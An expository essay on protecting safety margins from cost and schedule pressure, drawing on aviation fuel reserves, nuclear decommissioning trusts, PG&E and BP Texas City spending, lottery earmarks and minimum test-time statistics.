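# Ring-fencing safety margins against cost and schedule pressure

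## Safety margins and the ways of reserving them

A safety margin is the money, time, staff or capacity that an organisation keeps beyond what normal output needs, so that errors and surprises do not become accidents. It can be two spare weeks before a launch, an extra nurse on a night shift, or a second pump that sits idle while the main one runs. It is a form of slack, the general term for an organisation's spare resources. It can look unnecessary from the outside, and managers often take it when budgets tighten or deadlines slip. Ring-fencing a margin means reserving it for one purpose by a rule that the people under cost or schedule pressure cannot change alone. Organisations that run hazardous technology do this mainly with reserved budgets, minimum test times, safety units that have their own authority and money, and minimum staffing levels. Companies that develop AI now face the same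 problem of designing rules to protect their margins.

Airliners carry reserve fuel as a safety margin. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAT.OP.MPA.181 Fuel scheme* requires airlines to plan fuel for taxiing, the trip and contingencies, and normally for reaching an alternate airport. It also requires a final reserve, which must last at least 30 minutes in a turbine-engined aircraft. Pilots plan to land with this reserve unused, and on nearly every flight it only adds weight.

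On 3 October 2025, a Ryanair flight from Pisa to Prestwick in Scotland needed its final reserve. *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds* (Haynes, 2026) summarises the findings of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). Windshear, a sudden change in the wind, made the crew abandon two approaches at Prestwick and one at Edinburgh. In between, Manchester Airport turned down a diversion that it should have accepted. The aircraft eventually landed at Manchester with 363 kg of fuel, against a required final reserve of about 1,100 kg, and nobody was hurt. If the flight had left Pisa without its final reserve, it would have been about 740 kg short. The AAIB also investigated a Boeing 787 that landed at Birmingham below its final reserve in December 2023, again after windshear and a refused diversion to another airport. No planner would have predicted either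 sequence in detail, which is why the reserve is general.

A margin like this is easy to take because a manager can see what six more weeks of testing would cost, but nobody can point to the accident those weeks prevented. Repenning and Sterman (2001) described this problem in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. Taking the margin also tends to do no apparent harm for a while. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pointed out that where a hazardous process has several layers of defence, a breach of one layer has "no immediate, visible effect", so the layers are likely to decay together while cost pressure dominates. From the court reports, he interpreted the Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge ferry disasters as the end of a long drift rather than a coincidence of separate errors. *The Capability Trap*, whose cases include the collapse of the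 I-35 bridge in Minneapolis, describes how such decay can reinforce itself, as pressure for short-run output crowds out maintenance, performance falls, and the pressure grows.

### A ten-week example

Suppose a project plans thirty weeks of building and ten weeks of final testing, with a launch date at the end of week 40 that nobody is willing to move. Building takes thirty-six weeks, which leaves four for testing. Nobody judged four weeks to be enough; it is just what remained after the delay. With a test team of twelve, the project now has 48 tester-weeks instead of the planned 120. If one of the tests is a 1,000-hour endurance run, it will take almost six weeks however many people watch it, so it no longer fits before the launch.

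Reserving the test budget prevents the project from spending it on the building overrun. The test manager can use the money to hire a second crew of twelve and a second test rig, which gets 96 of the 120 tester-weeks done by week 40. The endurance run still does not fit, and money helps there only if it pays for a later launch, including the extra wages and any penalties owed to customers.

A minimum test time is one kind of floor, which is an amount of money, time, staff or computing power that nobody may undercut. If the floor is ten weeks, the earliest launch is the end of week 46, and all the tests fit, including the endurance run. The pressure then shifts to when testing began. A project manager who declares that testing has begun in week 30, while the builders are still at work, can claim ten full weeks by week 40.

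An independent safety function is a unit whose authority, pay and budget do not depend on the managers whose work it checks. Its head would look at what the four-week plan leaves out and might refuse to approve the launch until the endurance run is complete. If the run starts as soon as building ends, the launch would be at about the end of week 42. Another head might insist on week 46, or accept week 40 with restrictions on use. The outcome depends on one office's judgement and on whether that office can survive refusing approval.

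A staffing floor stops managers from moving testers to other work, but it doesn't restore lost test time. When a project is six weeks late, its managers will want testers to help finish the building work. If six of the twelve are still doing so during the last four weeks, the 48 tester-weeks become 24. With a floor of twelve qualified testers, the test period is still short but has a full team.

Only the minimum test time restores the planned ten weeks by itself. It is also the least flexible of the four, because it delays the project by six weeks whether or not the last few tests matter much. A designer would probably want to combine it with some reserved money, since the managers of a project that cannot afford the delay will press hard for an exception.

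Crossrail, the railway under London now called the Elizabeth line, had a similar problem. *Completing Crossrail* (2019), by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, attributes much of the trouble to the December 2018 opening date that the sponsors and the company building the line had agreed in 2010. When contracts ran late, the company kept the date and compressed the remaining schedule. In early 2018 it began alternating construction with train and signalling tests. The software was also late, so the tests produced few meaningful results and took up time and space that the builders needed. That year the company also cut its central programme and risk management staff because it expected to be finishing, and it later had to rehire. It gave up the date in August 2018. The National Audit Office's *Crossrail a progress update* (2021) put the delay at up to three and a half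 years and the funding at £18.8 billion, up from £14.8 billion in 2010.

Crossrail, though not an accident case, shows that testing can occupy weeks on a calendar and yield very little. A minimum test time would not have rescued the project, because the contracts and the lack of a realistic plan did as much damage as the deadline. The sponsors had also given the company so much autonomy that, in the later stages, they had few contractual means of stepping in.

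### Five questions for any protection

Two floors set at the same number can work quite differently, depending on who controls them and what counts towards them. Anyone designing or judging a protection can start with five questions, all of which have unusually clear answers for the fuel reserve. Some of those answers come from the CAA's *CAT.OP.MPA.280 In-flight fuel management*, the British text that applied until 30 October 2025.

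1. *How much of what unit, measured against what base?* The final reserve is 30 minutes of flying, and the current rule fixes how an airline must count them: at holding speed, 1,500 feet above the airfield, at the aircraft's estimated mass on arrival. Without those conditions an airline could shrink the 30 minutes by assuming a lighter aircraft. A percentage needs a base, the total against which to measure it. A floor of 10% of this year's budget is £5 million when the budget is £50 million. If the company cuts the budget to £40 million, the floor drops to £4 million, so the protection weakens at the moment when pressure is highest. With last year's budget as the base it would have stayed at £5 million.

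2. *Who is the holder?* The holder is the person or body that controls the margin and decides whether to release it. In flight this is the commander, who feels schedule pressure like everyone else at an airline but is also sitting in the aircraft. In the ten-week example, a project manager who controls both the launch date and the test weeks has every reason to trade one for the other.

3. *When may the holder release it?* A margin that nobody may ever use is worthless, because surprises are what it is for, and one that the holder may release for convenience is not protected. The earlier British text drew the line in two places. If fuel ran lower than planned, the commander could weigh traffic and weather and decide to burn the fuel meant for reaching the alternate airport. The final reserve had to stay intact unless there was an emergency. Many other industries add a waiver, which is formal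 permission to go below a floor or depart from a safety requirement in a particular case. Who may grant waivers, and how many they grant, matters as much as the height of the floor.

4. *How is compliance checked?* The commander had to check the remaining fuel at regular intervals and record it. Current guidance, the CAA's *GM1 CAT.OP.MPA.185 Fuel scheme*, gives every 30 minutes as an example for short flights and every 60 for longer ones. It also advises airlines to log every fuel emergency and, where the aircraft can record it automatically, the fuel left after touchdown. Fuel has a gauge. Test quality and staff competence do not, and checks on them take more work.

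5. *What happens on a breach?* A commander who calculates that the aircraft will land with less than its final reserve must declare an emergency. IFALPA's *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, sets out the international wording, under which the call is "MAYDAY FUEL". Haynes reports that the commander of the Ryanair flight made that call before turning south for Manchester. So the breach becomes public before the landing, while air traffic controllers can still help, and in this case investigators followed it up.

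Both aircraft landed with less than the required fuel reserve, but neither landing was a failure of the rule, because the crews used the margin in an emergency, announced that they were doing so and left a record. The rule would fail if a crew routinely landed with 20 minutes of fuel and told nobody, even if no aircraft ever ran out.

### Fixed rules and standards

A protection can take the form of a fixed rule, such as "ten weeks of testing", or of a standard, such as "adequate resources for testing". Lawyers and economists have long argued over this choice. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated it largely as a question of when the work of deciding what the law requires is done. A rule usually takes more work to write, because its drafters must settle the content in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone subject to it must work out what it means before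 acting, and a judge or inspector must do so again afterwards. People are therefore more likely to comply with a rule whose meaning they can easily establish. But a rule can cover too much or too little. Ten weeks may be far too long for a minor update to a proven design and far too short for a new one.

The argument for standards is good where technology changes quickly. Rasmussen noted that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed prescriptions. Meanwhile, employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards had made it much easier for regulators to protect workers. He also recorded the public worry that such duties are loose and hard to enforce because they leave so much to companies.

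That worry is stronger for safety margins than for most things. In the ten-week example, the project manager knows far better than any inspector what six more weeks would cost, and under a duty of "adequate testing" can exaggerate the figure. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) analyses cases where only the regulated party knows its compliance costs, and finds that standards allow strategic behaviour that rules avoid. Even without such behaviour, the people who must decide what "adequate" means will often do so in week 36, with the launch four weeks away, and may honestly conclude that four weeks is enough.

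The British fuel scheme combines a standard with a fixed minimum. An airline must carry enough fuel to complete the flight safely with allowance for deviations, but whatever amount it judges to be enough, the final reserve may not fall below 30 minutes. The crew of the Ryanair flight had taken extra fuel because of the storm forecast, which a single fixed number could not have taken into account. For a margin under pressure, this combination seems better than either form alone because it lets people use their judgement to add to the minimum but not to reduce it.

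Rasmussen would have objected to relying on the size of the floor. He thought that people adapt to wide margins and use them up, and that excessive margins "are likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". He preferred to identify the boundary of safe operation and make it visible to the people working near it. A written floor with a regular check helps to do this, provided that the number is related to where the danger lies and isn't just a large round figure that everybody privately regards as padding.

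### Substitution

Even a precise floor protects only what it measures, so substitution is still possible. This means meeting the floor on paper while cutting safety resources it doesn't cover or relabelling other work as safety.

A hypothetical plant spends £10 million a year on safety, with £4 million going to inspections and £6 million to maintenance and training. A regulator sets a floor of £6 million for inspections. The plant raises real inspection spending to £5 million and reaches the floor by reclassifying £1 million of existing product quality checks as inspections. It then cuts maintenance and training to £4 million. The plant complies and its accounts show inspection spending up by half, but its real safety spending has fallen from £10 million to £9 million.

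A project can also meet a floor on time or staff while cutting something the floor doesn't protect. It can keep its ten weeks of testing but halve the number of testers, or keep twelve testers but replace the experienced ones with trainees. Someone checking only the protected line would miss these cuts. To catch them, a checker also needs records of the unprotected safety resources from before and after the floor took effect, and a definition of safety work that the organisation cannot rewrite for itself.

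## Reserving money for safety

Money is the easiest safety resource to count and also the easiest to move, because a dollar taken from inspections can pay for anything else. Protecting it requires deciding where to hold it and what happens to any money left at the end of the year. Owners of American nuclear plants must secure the money for dismantling them, usually in trusts outside their own control. California's utilities hold their safety money themselves but must refund some of it to customers if it goes unspent. Many other companies have only a line in the annual budget, and whoever approves the next budget can shrink it.

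### Trusts outside the company

When a nuclear plant closes, its owner must clean up the radioactive parts of the site before the regulator will end the licence. The bill for this decommissioning comes when the plant no longer earns anything, so an owner who is short of cash will be tempted to start saving later. The NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, a rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission better known as 10 CFR 50.75, sets a minimum amount by formula. For a pressurised-water reactor with a thermal power of P megawatts, where P is between 1,200 and 3,400, the minimum in millions of January 1986 dollars is

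75 + 0.0088 × P

Larger reactors need a flat $105 million, and smaller ones are treated as 1,200 megawatts. Boiling-water reactors need more, 104 + 0.009 × P million dollars, up to a maximum of $135 million. Each year the owner must multiply the result by at least 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B, where L, E and B are escalation factors for labour, energy and waste burial. L and E come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and B comes from an NRC report.

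For a 3,000-megawatt pressurised-water reactor, the formula gives $101.4 million. If, to use invented numbers, labour and energy now cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial ten times as much, the multiplier is 1.95 + 0.39 + 2.2 = 4.54, and the minimum is about $460 million. The minimum depends on the reactor's size and on government price data, so it does not fall when the owner's finances worsen.

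The money must be held in an account "outside the administrative control of the licensee", such as a trust. The account holder must be a government agency or an institution whose operations a federal or state agency regulates and examines. For owners that are not regulated electric utilities, the trust's terms must also forbid it to buy the owner's securities, so that a company in trouble cannot borrow the money back by selling bonds to the trust.

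Before decommissioning starts, the trustee may pay out only if the NRC has had 30 working days' written notice and the responsible NRC director has not objected in that time. Payments for taxes and the fund's running costs are exempt from this rule. All other payments may go only to decommissioning expenses or into another approved form of financial assurance. The owner reports on the fund at least every two years, and every year once the plant is within five years of closing. Before the NRC (2002) added the terms on trust agreements, its staff had reviewed such agreements case by case when licences changed hands.

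The rule lets a parent company that passes a financial test guarantee the costs instead of paying into a trust, which leaves the money inside the corporate group until the costs come due. Owners may also ask the NRC for an exemption, and spent fuel is a common reason. The rule's minimum amount excludes the cost of removing and disposing of spent fuel, and of demolishing buildings that are not radioactive, but the owner of a closed plant must look after the fuel without any income from selling electricity. The NRC has allowed such owners to use trust money to manage spent fuel.

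Suppose a trust holds $700 million, the clean-up estimate is $600 million, and the owner gets permission to spend $90 million on fuel storage. The trust still covers the estimate, but its margin falls from $100 million to $10 million, and a 5% overrun would leave it $20 million short. This may be a reasonable use of a surplus, but it depends heavily on the estimate, which the owner has an interest in keeping low. Still, an outside body decides on the owner's written request, a check that most safety budgets lack. The NRC's *Regulatory Improvements for Power Reactors Transitioning to Decommissioning* includes a staff recommendation that decommissioning documents contain information on spent fuel planning, which would put both claims on the money, clean-up and fuel storage, in the same documents.

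Decommissioning suits a trust because it is a distinct job done once, at the end. Routine maintenance is ongoing and harder to separate from other work, and a leaking valve should not have to wait six weeks for a notice period to end. A company could still copy the structure by paying the year's inspection budget into an outside account in January. The account manager could pay invoices for listed jobs immediately, and only other jobs would need notice and consent.

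### Accounts that return unspent money

State regulators approve the rates that American utilities with local monopolies charge. In California, the utility forecasts its costs, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides how much of the forecast customers should pay for. The CPUC's *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016) explains that the CPUC authorises money for broad categories of work, and that the utility may move it between projects as circumstances change. If the utility spends less than the authorised amount on operating expenses, the difference can become profit for its shareholders. Underspending on capital projects also raises profit in the short term but lowers it later, because the utility earns a return on what it builds. The incentive to underspend therefore lasts longer for operating expenses, which include patrols,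 inspections and much repair work.

A one-way balancing account removes this gain because the utility must return unspent money to customers. The utility also cannot recover spending above a set cap. A two-way account also returns unspent money, but it lets the utility recover overspending that the regulator finds reasonable. Suppose the CPUC authorises $100 million for leak repairs and caps recovery at that amount. Ignoring tax, the effect on shareholders is as follows.

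| Actual spending | No balancing account | One-way account | Two-way account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Gain $20 million | No gain | No gain |
| $100 million | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| $110 million | Lose $10 million | Lose $10 million | No loss if the regulator accepts the extra |

The one-way account stops the company from profiting by leaving leaks alone, but it does not ensure that the leaks are repaired, and the unspent $20 million goes toward lower bills. Shareholders also still pay when crews find more leaks than forecast, which discourages thorough searches. To put repairs ahead of refunds, a designer could keep unspent money in the account for the same work next year and allow two-way treatment for defects that need urgent repair.

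### The San Bruno audit

On 9 September 2010 a gas transmission pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) ruptured in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes. These figures come from the CPUC's *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013), in which the regulator's safety staff argued their case against the company. Federal investigators attributed the accident to a badly welded section of pipe, installed in 1956, and to an inspection programme that failed to find it. The CPUC staff also blamed budget limits, which they said had pushed PG&E's engineers towards a cheaper and less thorough inspection method. For the higher-stress lines, the engineers had strongly preferred in-line inspection, which sends a device through the pipe.

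The staff had commissioned Overland Consulting to compare what PG&E's gas transmission and storage business was authorised to spend with what it did spend. *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (Harpster, 2012), by the audit's manager, gives revised figures for 1997 to 2010. Operating spending was $981.1 million against an authorised $1,021.0 million, a shortfall of $39.9 million. Capital spending was $1,616.5 million against $1,733.1 million, a shortfall of $116.7 million. The combined shortfall was just under 6% of the authorised total. Operating spending fell short in twelve of the fourteen years, usually by a few million dollars. Capital spending varied much more. It was less than half the authorised amount in 1999 and well above the authorised amount in 2002.

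From 1999 to 2010, PG&E's transmission and storage business collected $435 million more than it needed to earn its authorised return. Harpster attributed $244 million of this to revenue above the authorised level, so underspending on pipes can explain only part of the surplus. The figures also cover transmission and storage spending in general, without listing safety separately. The surplus is evidence that PG&E could have spent more on its pipelines, but weaker evidence of how much safety work PG&E left undone.

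PG&E disputed that it had underspent. Its expert, Matthew O'Loughlin, calculated that the company had overspent by $19 million on operations and $262 million on capital. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, a summary by Brattle, the consultancy that prepared PG&E's analysis, likewise concludes that spending equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts.

On capital, the two experts used practically the same figure for actual spending but differed by $378 million over how much the CPUC had authorised. For much of the period the CPUC had approved settlements on rates, and for the early years both experts had to infer the capital budget behind those rates. Harpster's team worked backwards from the approved revenue to the amount of new plant that would have given PG&E its authorised return. For the later years, O'Loughlin projected from the plant values in a 2005 settlement. For 2008, the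 audit put authorised capital spending at $222.0 million and O'Loughlin put it at $89.7 million.

Harpster's objection to the second figure seems sound, since a 2005 value can't show what PG&E planned to build in 2008. But two accountants should not have to argue about the size of a safety budget years after an explosion. Most of this dispute could not have arisen if the CPUC had written the amount into each decision and listed the work it was to pay for. A second Overland audit, of PG&E's smaller gas lines, found that money meant for those lines had not been used on them, but, as Claims Journal (2013) reported, the auditors could not determine exactly how PG&E had spent it. PG&E disputed some of those findings too.

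The penalty case led to another kind of reserve. The CPUC's *Decision Different of President Picker* (2015) reduced a proposed fine of $950 million, payable to the state, to $300 million. According to a compliance report by PG&E, the CPUC's final order also required the company to set up a Shareholder Funded Gas Transmission Safety Account, with detailed accounting. Requiring shareholders to pay for safety work punishes the same people as a fine, but also improves the pipelines.

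California's wider response was to require utilities to compare their actual and authorised spending every year. PG&E has filed spending reports since 2011, according to the CPUC's page *Risk Spending Accountability Reports*, and a 2014 decision required annual reports from all four of the state's large energy utilities. The reports cover spending on safety, reliability and maintenance, and utilities must explain the larger differences. CPUC staff then review each report.

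The CPUC staff's first study of this kind, which covered 2014 and 2015, shows why the breakdown of spending matters. PG&E spent $7.99 billion of an authorised $8.06 billion over the two years, but it spent less than half of the authorised operating money for mapping its gas distribution network, although the CPUC had called this mapping a safety priority. It also spent 38% less than authorised on replacing gas mains in 2014. PG&E said it had moved money to replacing leaking service lines, the small pipes that run to individual buildings, and spending in the category that includes those lines did rise. This may well have been the right decision, but PG&E could not have made it if spending in every category had been frozen. Regulators who checked only the total would not have seen the change.

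Some categories of spending now have their own accounts. The CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025) lists nineteen balancing accounts. Through the one for in-line inspection, PG&E spent $100.8 million on capital work in 2024. Its engineers had struggled to get money for this method before the San Bruno pipeline explosion.

### An ordinary budget line at Texas City

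At BP's Texas City refinery, no rule separated safety spending from the general cost target. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and that total maintenance spending fell by 41% during the 1990s. In 1999, after the merger with Amoco, BP's chief executive set business units a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25% from their 1998 level by 2001.

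At the refinery, the target applied to fixed costs, with no mention of safety. Fixed costs are those that don't vary with production, such as pay, training and routine maintenance. A manager can cut them without losing any output that quarter, but they pay for much of a refinery's safety margin. Texas City reduced its fixed cash costs by 23% in one year, after inflation. The cuts affected inspection staff, the central training organisation, fire drills and safety committee meetings. Capital spending to keep the plant safe and meet legal requirements fell by $33 million, or 45%. The head of another BP refinery considered the target unsafe after a decade of cuts and refused to carry it out in full, so the size of the cut depended partly on how firmly the local manager resisted.

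A 2002 study recommended spending $235 million more on maintenance at Texas City. Soon afterwards, BP's refining managers in London declared a financial "crisis mode" and told the refineries to curb spending. A 2003 audit found a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent the money they had and did not ask for enough to deal with the risks they knew about. In late 2004 BP's refining leadership called for another 25% cut for 2005. The refinery's head objected and won back less than half of it. Yet the refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, the most in its history, so a rule that protected safety spending only in hard times would not have helped.

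Nobody can show that a protected budget would have prevented the explosion, because the Board also found poor oversight, unreported near misses and managers who watched injury rates instead of the condition of the plant. But some of the failures were fairly directly connected with money. Before the unit started up, managers had found that three pieces of equipment needed for safe operation were faulty, and nobody had repaired them. Merritt (2007) testified to Congress for the Board that budget pressure had helped to reduce training positions by nearly 75%.

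In announcing its report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called on the federal workplace safety regulator to require companies to evaluate the safety impact of budget cuts. This would force someone to write the danger down, but it leaves the decision with the executives who want the cut. A stronger internal rule for a refinery might read:

> The refinery will spend at least $10 million a year on inspecting and repairing pressure equipment, as listed in Schedule A. This amount rises with the wage and materials indices named there and does not depend on the refinery's budget or profit. Only the board's safety committee may lower it or release money for another use, and only after receiving a written assessment of the effect on safety. The committee will tell the workforce and the regulator of each decision within a week. Unspent money stays in this budget line for the same work.

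A refinery manager facing a 25% target could not change this line alone, but the company's board could, so an internal rule is weaker than a trust. The company could strengthen the rule by writing the same terms into its operating permit, insurance policy or a loan agreement, so that changing them also requires an outsider's consent. It could also give the money to a safety body with its own budget, as discussed in a later section. Even then, the clause has a major weakness because it protects only the $10 million.

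### How much an earmarked dollar adds

The best measurements of this loophole come from public finance. Many American states run lotteries, and some earmark the profits, reserving them by law for schools. If a legislature already spends far more on schools than the lottery brings in, the earmark hardly constrains it. It can put $100 million of lottery profit into schools, take out $100 million of ordinary tax money, and still obey the law. Conventional economic reasoning therefore predicts that such an earmark will have no effect on total school spending.

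Researchers have found that earmarking has some effect on spending. Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, used data over time from states with lotteries, 16 of the 38 having earmarked profits for primary and secondary schools. They estimated that 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar ended up in school spending, and they rejected a dollar-for-dollar increase. *Does Earmarking Matter?* estimated that an earmarked dollar of lottery profit raised education spending by about 36 cents more than a dollar without an earmark. This second figure measures what the earmark itself added, rather than the share of the dollar that reached schools, so it is more useful for someone deciding whether to ring-fence money that already exists.

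*The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, by Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker, describes how earmarking lottery money for schools could either raise or lower other school funding. A visible earmark may raise the political reward for spending on schools, so legislators add more of their own. It may also persuade voters that the lottery has taken care of schools, which lets legislators move ordinary money elsewhere. The same could easily happen with a well-advertised safety fund.

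Total funding can rise while funding for a particular purpose falls. In *Supplement or Supplant?*, Bell, Wehde and Stucky studied lottery earmarks for higher education. They found that total appropriations rose slightly and that financial aid based on merit grew a great deal, while aid based on need fell. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue*, an account of the same research, notes that few if any safeguards stop states from using lottery money to replace ordinary funding, whereas Title I, the federal programme for schools with many poor pupils, has such safeguards.

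These percentages should not be used in a forecast for a refinery. Lottery profits are new revenue, but a company often fills a safety reserve with money it already had, in which case the reserve could add nothing to safety spending. Voters and teachers' unions can see a state's school budget, but few outsiders can see what a company spends on training its operators, so I expect substitution to be easier for a company than for a legislature. Substitution is harder when the reserve covers nearly all of a plant's safety spending, because there is little left outside it to cut. The mechanism does carry over, as does the finding that it operates even when the law states the purpose of the money quite clearly.

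Suppose the refinery with the $10 million clause was already spending $40 million a year on safety. It finds the extra $10 million. Its managers then use the reserve to pay for $3 million of repairs that the ordinary budget was going to cover, and cut that budget by $3 million. They cut training by $2 million because safety "now has its own fund". They also spend $1 million of the reserve on new pumps meant to raise output.

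| $ million | Before | After, in the accounts | After, in real safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety budget | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Reserve | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 45 | 44 |

A company can announce a $10 million safety reserve while its accounts show an increase of $5 million and its real safety spending rises by $4 million.

One more sentence in the clause would recover most of the difference: "Safety spending outside this reserve may not fall below $40 million, adjusted by the same indices." Managers would then have to put $5 million back, and a strict reading of Schedule A would recover the last million. But the extra sentence would also block real savings. If drones can do a $2 million inspection for $1 million, the refinery would still have to spend the other million on something. The safety committee could allow a lower figure for a documented saving if it checks that the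 inspections are as thorough as before. A designer would face the same problem with a reserve of computing power, such as the one OpenAI pledged for safety research.

### Signs that the money is leaking

Underspending is the simplest warning sign, but one year's figure is weak evidence. Projects can run late for good reasons, and PG&E's 8% shortfall in 2014 was followed by a 7% excess in 2015. A small shortfall that recurs is more worrying, and reporting rules can miss it. California's current rules require a utility to explain a difference in operating expenses if it exceeds $10 million, or if it exceeds both $5 million and 20% of the authorised amount. If these limits had applied to the total operating figures in Harpster's audit, only one of the twelve years of underspending would have needed an explanation. This is only a rough test, because the real limits apply to individual programmes,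 which can have larger differences that cancel out in the total. A limit on the running total of differences over several years would be a sensible addition.

A safety programme can also overspend its budget and still complete less work than planned. In 2024 PG&E spent $252.2 million on one programme for replacing deteriorated overhead electrical equipment, against an authorised $144.9 million. Each unit cost $14,149 instead of the $7,415 assumed in the authorised budget. At those unit costs, the actual spending would cover about 17,800 units and the authorised budget about 19,500, so the programme appears to have done about 9% less work than budgeted while spending 74% more. In its review, the CPUC also asks for the number of completed units where a programme has them, and a safety budget should likewise set minimums for both dollars spent and jobs completed.

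Deferred maintenance often shows up as extra spending elsewhere. Cal Advocates, the office that represents utility customers before the CPUC, complained that PG&E had failed for five straight years to finish its planned replacement of overhead power lines and had underspent on it by $101 million. In 2024 alone, the company overspent by about $220 million on emergency replacements. The office believes the unfinished work caused the overspending, which is plausible, though storms and higher prices also raise emergency costs. At Texas City, maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, and a significant part of the increase paid for unplanned shutdowns and breakdowns. The refinery was spending more on maintenance than comparable plants, and its managers aimed to close the gap by cutting 25%. They would have learned more by separating planned from emergency work and counting overdue repairs.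 The refinery closed 95% of its process safety actions on time in 2002 but 79% in 2004. The process safety manager noted that the rate had fallen after it was no longer part of the bonus formula.

Relabelling is harder to see because it leaves the total intact. In the San Bruno dispute, O'Loughlin counted $22 million that PG&E had spent responding to the explosion as ordinary operating spending for 2010, which helped turn a shortfall into an excess. Harpster removed it, arguing that the costs resulted from PG&E's own violations of safety rules. Labels for delay can also change. The CPUC's reporting rules offer "deferred" as a status for late projects, but in its 2024 report PG&E used "rescheduled" instead for work that included 33 capital projects. The company said that several labels could fit the same activity and that it had used its best judgement. The change may not have been meant to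 mislead, but a reader searching the report for deferred work would have found none under that name.

To catch a relabelled project, someone has to compare invoices with finished work and ask whether the company would have done the job anyway. California's annual reports start from the utility's own figures, and CPUC staff found tables in the 2024 report that PG&E had to correct. Cal Advocates attached to its comments on the previous year's report a list of unaccounted-for funds and unfinished work, and emails about PG&E answers it considered inadequate. Ava Community Energy, a local public electricity supplier, has an interest in lower PG&E rates. Its *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) states that the CPUC still does not regularly audit whether utilities spend approved money as authorised, and recommends that it hire more auditors.

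## Setting minimum test times

Time is harder to divert than money, but a manager can still stop a test early, and a minimum test time forbids that. Whoever sets the minimum has to decide how rare and how slow to appear a failure the test should catch, because rare failures and slow ones can require quite different tests. If a pill harms one patient in a thousand within a day of the first dose, researchers need many patients but little time. If it damages most patients' livers after nine months, a few dozen patients are enough, but researchers have to follow them for nine months.

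### What a test without failures proves

Suppose an engine runs for n hours without failing. It may be very reliable, or it may be a poor engine that got lucky. Statisticians deal with this by working out how high the failure rate could be before that much luck becomes implausible. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5% gives

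e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system runs for n hours with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. This is called the rule of three, and it also applies to patients in a drug trial. If a drug harms each patient with probability p, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n when n is large.

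For a 150-hour test, the bound is 3/150 = 0.02 failures per hour, or one failure every 50 hours. The test can rule out only failure rates higher than this, which no airline would want anyway. An engine that fails once in 1,000 hours on average, still far too often for passenger service, would pass the test with probability e^(−0.15), or about 86%.

| Hours without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Time needed on one rig running day and night |
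|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 in 50 hours | 6 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 hours | 12 or 13 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 4 months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |

Even with thirty rigs, the test in the last row would take more than a year. And extra rigs help only with failures that occur at random. The formula treats thirty engines run for five hours each as equal to one engine run for 150 hours, but a crack that needs 100 hours to grow would appear only in the 150-hour run.

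The formula also assumes that the design stays the same. If the engine fails in hour 140 and the engineers redesign the broken part, those 140 hours don't count toward the new design. If they keep the design and finish the test with one failure in 150 hours, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or one failure every 32 hours.

Engineers partly compensate for limited test time by making test hours harsher than normal use, so that 150 of them cause wear that would otherwise take much longer. Estimating how much longer requires knowledge of how engines wear out, which the rule of three does not provide.

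### Engine hours, flying hours and patient numbers

The American endurance test for aircraft engines relies on hours of harsh running. Under 14 CFR 33.87, a turbine engine must run for at least 150 hours, which for most engines means a six-hour sequence repeated 25 times. The standard sequence for aeroplane engines includes an hour of alternating five-minute periods at take-off power and at idle, and 90 minutes at the highest power that the engine may sustain without a time limit. An airliner normally uses take-off power for only a few minutes per flight.

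The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 33.49 Endurance test* sets the same total of 150 hours for piston engines, which wear out differently from turbine engines. This suggests that the total is partly a convention and that the test's effectiveness depends mostly on the sequence of runs. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Engine Harmonization Working Group* (2021), a letter to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), records a unanimous vote to accept a report on an alternative test for turbine engines. The alternative also lasts 150 hours.

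The manufacturer must also test the complete aircraft, in what is called function and reliability flying. The rule for this, 14 CFR 21.35, appears in a training course by ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair stations. It requires enough flying to give "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and work properly. Like the British fuel scheme, it also sets a fixed minimum, which is 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine not previously used in a certified aircraft and 150 hours otherwise. For the 300 hours, the engines must conform to a type certificate, so flying with prototype engines does not count.

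Regulators also specify which flying counts towards the minimum. Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company, quotes European guidance that lets a manufacturer count flying towards the 300 hours if the engines and their systems do not differ significantly from the final version. A substantial part of the flying should be on a single aircraft very close to the final design, on a continuous schedule, as though it were already in service. It should include a range of weather conditions and airfields. The American rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), also requires flying to stop if the company's test pilot is unwilling to make a required flight, or if the testers find a defect that may make further data meaningless. Flying may resume only after the company shows that it has corrected the problem.

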